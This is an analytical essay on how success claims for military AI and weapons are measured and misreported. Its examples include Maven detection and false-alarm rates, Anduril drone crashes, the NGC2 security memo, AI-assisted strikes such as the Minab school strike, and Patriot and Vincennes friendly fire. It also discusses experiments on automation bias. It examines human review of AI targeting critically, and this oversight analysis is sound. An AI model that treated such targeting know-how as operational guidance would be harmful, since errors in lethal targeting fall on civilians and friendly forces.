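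These cases weaken the argument for leaving the decision to the military more than they weaken the military's right to make it. Seventh Air Force and the Patriot office knew the mission and the enemy better than any outsider, but they were assessing their own work and produced figures that others could not confirm. A supplier's refusal would not have helped much either. A company that made excellent microphones for Igloo White had no false claim to withdraw and no way to correct the count of trucks. An independent office did reach a sound verdict on the Sergeant York, but the Army had ordered the first 146 guns before that office existed.

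Hurried purchases do not always fail. The Army used much the same fast strategy to buy the Multiple Launch Rocket System and had it in service in just over six years. GAO suggested several reasons for the difference. The rocket launcher was a simpler weapon, with no radar and no need to find or follow moving targets. The Army had also scheduled an operational test of production models before it committed to full production. When officials approved full production, they knew from the tests that the launcher still had some accuracy problems and that its reliability was one percent below the minimum.

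## Claims and results in AI-based systems

Programmers wrote the rules that the computers in the Sergeant York and the Patriot followed. A machine-learning recogniser learns from examples, so its success also depends on whether those examples resemble what troops will meet. Weapons that contain AI can also fail in the same ways as older weapons. A drone may crash because a rotor breaks, or miss because the enemy jams its radio link, and neither failure is evidence about whether its software can tell a tank from a truck.

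### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. With data from a second sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence was 90 percent.

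Narrow training images can cause both the errors and the false confidence. Developers train a recogniser by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on the training pictures. The recogniser can use any feature that separates the labels in those pictures. If every picture of a missile launcher shows it from the side, the program may depend on a long tube above a row of wheels. From overhead, the wheels are hidden and the tube looks like a thin rectangle, much like a shed roof.

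Many recognisers also cannot report that a view is unfamiliar. They score each answer on a fixed list and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. A confidence of 90 percent may then mean only that the picture looks more like a missile than like anything else on the list. Testers can check such a score by counting how many of the answers given with 90 percent confidence were right. On familiar pictures, about 90 percent may be right, which gives operators a reason to trust the score before they encounter unfamiliar pictures, where it no longer holds. Reporting only the most confident answers would not help much if the wrong ones score as high as the right ones.

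More varied training images are the obvious remedy, but armed forces have trouble getting them. Car companies can photograph pedestrians from every side, but military developers can rarely do the same with a Russian missile launcher. They therefore generate artificial images from real ones. These can supply a missing angle, but not a type of camouflage net that the developers don't know about.

Simpson gave a success rate without a number of trials, and the test changed both the viewing angle and the number of missiles, so it doesn't show which change caused the poor performance. The result is also old, and recognition software has improved greatly since. But the Air Force found the fault in an experiment and one of its own generals announced it, the reverse of what happened with the trucks in Laos. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for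 finding targets.

### Maven's detection rates

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to have AI identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google was an early contractor but left after its staff protested. The data company Palantir later built the main software platform. A week after combat trials began in the Middle East, the program was identifying objects with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

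Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, recounts that the software's first users in Somalia, who were special forces, found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human observers had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

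A detection program can have high overall accuracy even when most of its reports are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 video clips show a vehicle. A program that finds 80 of them, but also reports a vehicle in 180 of the 900 empty clips, is right about 80 percent of the clips, but 180 of its 260 reports are false. A programme office can truthfully announce 80 percent accuracy while soldiers, who see only the reports, switch the program off.

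Bloomberg published the best-known comparison between Maven and people in 2024. According to The Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times applies the same 60 and 84 percent to "objects" in general. That is a much broader claim, and a rate for tanks is poor evidence of how accurately other objects, such as ambulances, are identified.

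The program can still be useful despite its lower success rate, because it can examine far more pictures than an analyst. If 10,000 pictures contain 100 tanks, a program with a 60 percent success rate finds 60. An analyst with time for only 500 of the pictures would see about five tanks and recognise four. But if the program also reports a tank in 5 percent of the pictures without tanks, somebody has to sort the 60 real tanks from 495 false alarms. The published comparison would be much more useful if it included a false-alarm rate.

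Besides snow, the algorithms in Ukraine struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021–22 the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Such drastic selection is a good sign, but during the war the remaining algorithms still had to be trained to handle snow.

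The 2024 rates describe software that has changed since, and newer versions have probably improved. Most of the later figures, though, concern speed and use:

- **Targets.** Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it used large language models, and 5,000 a day with them.
- **Users.** More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, the platform built by Palantir, as Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported in September.
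- **Status.** In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

None of these figures is a success rate. If 5 percent of a system's targets are wrong, raising its output from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 raises the number of wrong targets from 50 a day to 250. The error rate would have to fall to 1 percent to keep the number at 50.

AI can also make mistakes when it recommends what to do about a target. In a July 2025 experiment, the Air Force used software to plan attacks on a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that the software produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of them would not have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes one kind of mistake,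 choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. The general in charge expected later versions to take such factors into account. Measuring only the speed of planning would not reveal these errors.

### Anduril's drones and boats

Anduril is an American company that makes drones and Lattice, the software that controls them and other weapons. The company has described its winged Altius drone, which can carry a camera or explosives, as ready for battle. In November 2025 an Altius that was dropped from an aircraft over Florida fell 8,000 feet to the ground, and another spiralled down in a separate test, according to an Air Force summary that Reuters obtained. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes a gap between the company's claims and the performance of some of its drones.

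Anduril replied that these were isolated examples from hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. It did not give the results of those flights, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed. Two crashes would be a failure rate of 1 percent in 200 flights, but 20 percent in ten. The flight hours are evidence that the drone often stays in the air, but they don't measure how often it finds or hits a target.

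Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023, two sources told Reuters. Soldiers of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as summarised in TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* attributes the failures to Russian jamming, which cut the drones' communications.

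Anduril acknowledged that jamming was a serious problem early in the war and left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent, as Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. This is more informative than anything else either side has published about the drones, although the figure is rough and not specific to Anduril's own models.

Some evidence is favourable. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The British defence ministry, which arranged a later delivery, reported that Ukraine's navy was satisfied with the drones. But Luckey's total has the same weakness as the count of trucks in Laos, because it leaves out how many drones it took and who confirmed the hits. Ukraine's armed forces treat such information as secret.

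The company's small helicopter drone, Ghost, also had trouble with jamming in Ukraine, and Anduril redesigned it as the Ghost X. One US brigade flew the new model on nearly 400 sorties. According to Anduril, the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against a mock enemy than units without it, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how effectiveness was measured. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance in heat, cold and high mountains but asked for better power management in extreme cold.

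In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats off California, and more than a dozen failed. They rejected commands and idled, drifting among other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them ashore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's account of a follow-up report in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software. They also accused Anduril of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed.

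The boats ran the same software and failed together, as the missile shield's battle groups might have. Testing the boats one at a time could easily have produced a good success rate and missed the problem.

Few of the reported failures are known to involve a mistaken judgement by AI:

| Event | Reported cause | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Altius in Ukraine, to 2024 | Jamming, lost communications | Radio link |
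| Ghost X spin, Germany, January 2025 | Rotor | Airframe |
| Drone boats, California, May 2025 | Software fault | Control software |
| Fury jet, ground test, summer 2025 | Nail in the engine | Airframe |
| Two Altius crashes, Florida, November 2025 | Not given | Unknown |
| YFQ-42A crash, California, April 2026 | Not given in early reports | Unknown |

The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, which defends Anduril, attributes a crash to a nail. The OECD's database of AI incidents treats the company's drone crashes as malfunctions of AI systems, but an AI program wrote the database's labels, and they are inconsistent. In the OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), one outlet's copy of the Reuters story is labeled an "incident", in which harm has happened, and another outlet's copy a "hazard",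 in which it might. Anyone who used such a database to estimate how often military AI misjudges its targets would be including mechanical failures in the count.

Anduril's main defence is that failures are a natural and intentional part of testing. This is a good answer to the crashes in Florida, since a company that never breaks a prototype is probably not testing it hard enough. But it is less convincing for the complaints from Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones in combat, and it does not justify calling a drone battle-ready before the tests are over.

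### Other makers' drones

The YFQ-42A in the table is an uncrewed jet that Anduril's competitor General Atomics built to fly alongside crewed fighters. One crashed after takeoff from the company's airport. Nobody was hurt, and the company suspended test flights, according to Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026). Sandboxx reports that the model had already entered low-rate production and had flown with control software from several suppliers. As with the Sergeant York, production began before basic testing was finished, though this time at a low rate.

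Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a rare field estimate of target recognition itself. He told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. It works better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. The estimate does not include the number of trials, but Matviyuk sells such drones and has no obvious reason to understate their performance. The company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

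### The Army's new command network

A targeting program can also give a wrong answer because someone has tampered with its data. The US Army wants its Next Generation Command and Control network (NGC2) to carry sensor data, messages and AI models for troops in the field. Anduril, working with Palantir and others, boasted that it had a prototype running in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Anduril later described on its website a live-fire exercise in which soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions, according to The Sunday Guardian.

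On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official at Army headquarters, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk". An enemy could probably gain lasting access unnoticed. Any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of what users did, and several applications from outside companies had serious vulnerabilities, according to Particle's *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", ExecutiveGov reports.

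The Army answered that it had already reduced the risks, Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

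The memo is consistent with the results of the 26 missions. The missions showed that the network could help soldiers fire guns, while Chiulli was asking what would happen if an enemy got inside it. A military buyer also caught a serious fault in a prototype, which supports leaving such checks to the armed forces. However, Chiulli was responsible for authorising the system's security, not for delivering it on time.

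In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to supply the network's shared data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By August security teams were scanning new software continuously, and every application went through a risk assessment before use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). These procedures are sensible, but outsiders would need the scan results to know how well they work.

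### Strikes that used AI

Deaths in AI-assisted strikes are hard to trace to a specific failure, because people may attack the wrong target even when the software works correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected his claim.

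Maven had correctly detected a vehicle but could not establish who was inside. Better detection can therefore lead to more mistaken attacks if commanders treat every new detection as a threat. Shabibi also examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found that harm to civilians had increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This finding undercuts the promise of fewer deaths but does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules governing them can change at the same time.

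The US military does not always know which strikes used AI. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped identify targets. The Pentagon later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was one of those Moore had described.

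Until an armed force records which strikes used AI, nobody can compare their error rate with that of other strikes, so nobody can confirm from combat whether AI makes attacks more or less accurate.

Airwars reports that Lavender, a system Israel has used in Gaza, at one stage identified 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. One Israeli intelligence source said they spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and has described its systems as tools for analysts. Israel has never officially acknowledged killing civilians in an AI-assisted strike.

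One person's anonymous account cannot establish how everyone used the system, and neither the length of the list nor the 20 seconds spent on each name gives an error rate. But the list is so long that even a 1 percent error rate would mean 370 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. That pace leaves little time to overcome automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

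The United States used AI on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The commentator Hudson says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the war. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the pace of precision strikes unmatched in modern American history. These figures don't measure how many strikes hit their intended targets.

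On the first day, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

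OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes the deaths to Maven's recommendations, but it is another AI-written summary. By contrast, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had produced the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame because they had fed Maven outdated data. Hudson writes that an initial US inquiry found American forces likely responsible, but the Pentagon has not published a final conclusion.

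If the former officials are right, better image recognition would not have saved the school. Testers could have measured Maven's success on thousands of labelled pictures without noticing that one database entry was ten years old. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that armed forces link several AI programs together, each passing its flaws to the next. If four steps are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only 81 percent of the time. A later step can correct an earlier one only if it uses different evidence, such as a recent satellite picture, rather than the same old record.

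The Pentagon also has fewer people to find such errors afterwards. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Hegseth cut the staff of its civilian protection centre by about 90 percent in February 2026 and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped select the school and, if so, whether a person had checked the target.

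## Whether operators catch the machine's errors

Many rules for military AI rely on a person to stop a mistaken attack. Anthropic refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones, and the Pentagon's senior review does not cover programs that only recommend targets. Both positions make sense if the person who approves an attack usually notices when the machine is wrong. An armed force could then field a target recogniser that makes many mistakes, because few of those mistakes would lead to an attack.

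Armed forces have relied on people this way for decades in air defence, where computers pick out targets and a crew decides whether to fire.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US and allied forces took about 60 Patriot units to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting a nuclear attack at the edge of space, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is more likely. Hawley is an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years and led the Army's research into the 2003 accidents.

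On 23 March a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. This looked to the crew like an attack on their battery. Their rules let them shoot in self-defence, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The crew had little to check the computer against. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio queries from their own side, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder doesn't reply either. Other radars might have shown that the object was an aircraft, but the Defense Science Board (2005), in its review of Patriot's performance in the war, found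 that Patriot, Navy ships and Air Force radar planes did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone".

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds, while a British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* puts it at about one minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even a minute is little time to overrule a warning of an incoming missile.

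After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted each target checked again before firing. Patriot units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. About ten days after the first accident, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a missile, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

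The second look was a real human check, but it failed because the officer did not know, or did not remember, what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and probably did not know that they had engaged an aircraft.

US Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft during the war, so 18 percent of their engagements were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, a far better record than Patriot's in 1991. *Machine Failing* gives a friendly-fire rate of 25 percent, or three engagements in 12, because it also counts an incident in which a US F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the plane.

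Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000. That rate and the 18 percent are both correct, because coalition flights outnumbered Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and even a very rare mistake about an aircraft could account for a large share of the shots. The board called the system a success, as a commander might after it stopped nine missiles, but a pilot flying over a Patriot battery would want to know why the mistakes had not been corrected.

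The Army had seen both faults before. Hawley found that operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix IFF. Later software did not fully correct the misclassification, and the Army did not teach crews about the problem. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors but never tested whether they could.

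Hawley describes a culture among Patriot crews of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", which grew out of Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in the Gulf War. Most of those interceptions had probably failed, so an inflated success rate was part of the reason crews didn't question the system in the next war. The Army also cut training after 1991 and gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers, who practised set drills more than judgement.

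In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode. By his account, a member of the Army's investigating team later said that the paper had "predicted everything". People tend to overstate how accurate their own warnings were, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and gave them too little control.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft, but it took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anybody can ask for permission. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at areas Patriot was defending. When the Army later tested new software and a larger command team, Hawley found that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent", partly because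 the test unit had been poorly trained.

### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

Unlike the operators in 2003, who accepted wrong information from a computer, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread information that was largely correct. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and helps match weapons to them. On 3 July 1988, in the Strait of Hormuz, the crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes after it appeared on radar, they fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

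Aegis altitude data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after takeoff, but the crew reported that it was descending toward the ship, as an attacker might. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. The Navy's investigation, as *Machine Failing* describes it, supports the narrower claim that the data were accurate. Vincennes is therefore better evidence that people misread displays under stress than that they disbelieve machines.

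It is still uncertain why the crew thought the climbing aircraft was descending. Aegis displayed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on a scratch pad during a battle. Someone may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for a loss of altitude.

Another possible explanation is that Aegis, which labels aircraft with numbers, gave the airliner a new number without alerting anyone and gave the old one to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have heard, correctly, that the plane with that number was descending.

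A person who reviews a machine's output can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Telling crews to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner.

### How procurement prepared both accidents

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that investigations should begin years before the accident, when the armed force orders the software. Most begin with the crew's last few minutes. Officials usually write down the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will operate it have little say until the final tests. Engineers call this method a waterfall because work flows down from each stage to the next and rarely back up.

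Ding traces three dangers to this method. The contractor may design confusing screens because it does not know how people work in combat, and it may fail to foresee how they will use the system. When operators find a fault, changing the design may by then be too expensive, so the armed force fields the system anyway and leaves the crew to work around the fault.

Aegis fits this account well. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its maker, RCA, had used similar systems on ships in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued, at one point "literally screaming", for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. He said the Navy's review of the written requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. Later tests were unrealistic. Government auditors found that they took place at a land site with no real missile firings, and that crews at other test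 ranges could work out roughly when and from where a threat would come.

Ding's account of Patriot relies largely on Hawley, who recalls an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel because it had already paid for it. Ding finds a similar pattern in the destroyer John S. McCain, whose touch-screen steering confused its crew before a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors.

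One older explanation is that accidents are inevitable in complex, fast systems because faults combine in ways nobody could predict. Ding accepts that the false missile track of 2003 partly fits this. A second emphasizes experienced crews and a culture of safety, which Patriot units lacked. Ding replies that even an expert crew would have had little time or information with which to overrule Patriot. The evidence for Ding's own theory includes engineers' memories of arguments they lost decades ago, and nobody can know whether Jaffe's indicator would have saved the airliner. Even so, an operator's approval is worth little if the screen the developer chose hides what the operator needs to see.

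Official inquiries tend to miss this. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

### Friendly fire in 2024 and 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile reached them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

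The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking the ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that operators had labelled the jets "unknown" and believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's combat centre was changing shifts at the time, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

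Most of the equipment that could have corrected the mistake was faulty. IFF was not working, and the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions had been failing for weeks. A radar plane overhead was having radar trouble, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the operators on duty did not know IFF had failed. The lack of a friendly signal would have looked to them like a sign of an enemy.

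The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available. They also found that the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. After the first reports of friendly fire came in, the officer who should have ordered a halt took almost five minutes to do so.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion. It leaves out the equipment, which would lead a reader to conclude that better crews were the whole answer. The War Zone reports that Navy officers told reporters the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

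Much less information is available about two accidents in 2026. On the night of 1 March, US time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. EurAsian Times quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 fired the missiles. New Lines Magazine suggested that a Patriot battery was responsible and linked the accident to the dangers of AI, without evidence that AI was involved.

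On 4 December a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command has preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*), but a full investigation is still open. Neither accident can yet count as evidence for or against human review.

### Petrov's false alarm

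The best-known case of an operator catching a machine's error occurred on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

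Petrov had reasons beyond the satellite data to doubt the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and separate ground radars did not confirm the launches. He also had minutes to think, and because his job was to report, he did not have to decide on the spot whether to fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had been drilled to trust the computer and faced what appeared to be a missile coming straight at them.

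Even so, Petrov was not certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on. People remember the case because his judgement was right. If the attack had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed the Soviet response. One success in an extraordinary situation shows that a person can catch such an error, but not how often people do.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can supply such rates, though under gentler conditions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds a teammate then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate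 was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With an AI teammate, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that learning more makes them aware of its limits.

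But changing an answer is not always a mistake. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and somebody that unsure has good reason to defer to a teammate. The nine-country results therefore measure willingness to defer more than automation bias.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to people closer to soldiers, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The easier rounds are the most useful because participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The paper's main figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower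 because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines. That figure looks too high. The AI gave correct advice in only about half the rounds, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct answers. The count appears to include everyone who did not switch answers, even people whose first answer was already right.

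The cadets' better results may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot establish this because the cadets were already better at the task in practice, with 77 percent right against 52 percent for the comparison group. They also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. None of the cadets had been on watch for eight hours when they took it, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

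The cadets also responded to what the researchers told them about testing. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the teammate was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-placed trust, and trusting a tested system more would be sensible in real life. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The cadets were in effect relying on a supplier's claim. Officers who have learned to respect testing may be easier to mislead if the tests never took place or were unrealistic.

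Other studies have produced mixed results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. They reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants facing an ethical decision in a military setting often questioned a robot's advice, and none described following it blindly. But they were making a moral choice rather than identifying a target, and people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

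A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one. A buyer therefore cannot assume that operators will catch the same share of errors in a better version of a machine as they did in an early, unreliable one. The better machine can still let fewer errors through, even if operators catch a smaller share of them. If a machine is wrong once in 100 cases and its operator catches a fifth of the errors, eight errors get through in every 1,000 cases, compared with 40 if it is wrong once in ten and the operator catches three-fifths.

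### When a person's approval helps

Some defences leave too little time for human review. Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that a mass ballistic missile attack would overwhelm people and that the machine must then handle most of the defence. Requiring an operator to approve each shot in such an attack would either slow the defence or become a formality. Safety then depends on the machine's error rate and on precautions that need no quick decision, such as the safe return corridors for friendly aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended.

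Attacks on buildings and parked vehicles usually allow more time for review, but only if commanders provide enough reviewers. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets a day and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who looks at the program's own picture of each target for 20 seconds might reject five of the 50, while one who spends ten minutes comparing it with a fresh picture from another source might reject 40. The quick review takes less than six hours of work a day, but the careful one takes 167 hours, which requires about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If the program's output rises to 5,000 targets a day, as Maven's reportedly did, the careful review needs more than 100 people.

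An armed force that speeds up the program without adding reviewers therefore shortens each review, whatever its rules require. How short reviews become in practice is disputed. According to early reports, operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds for each decision, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

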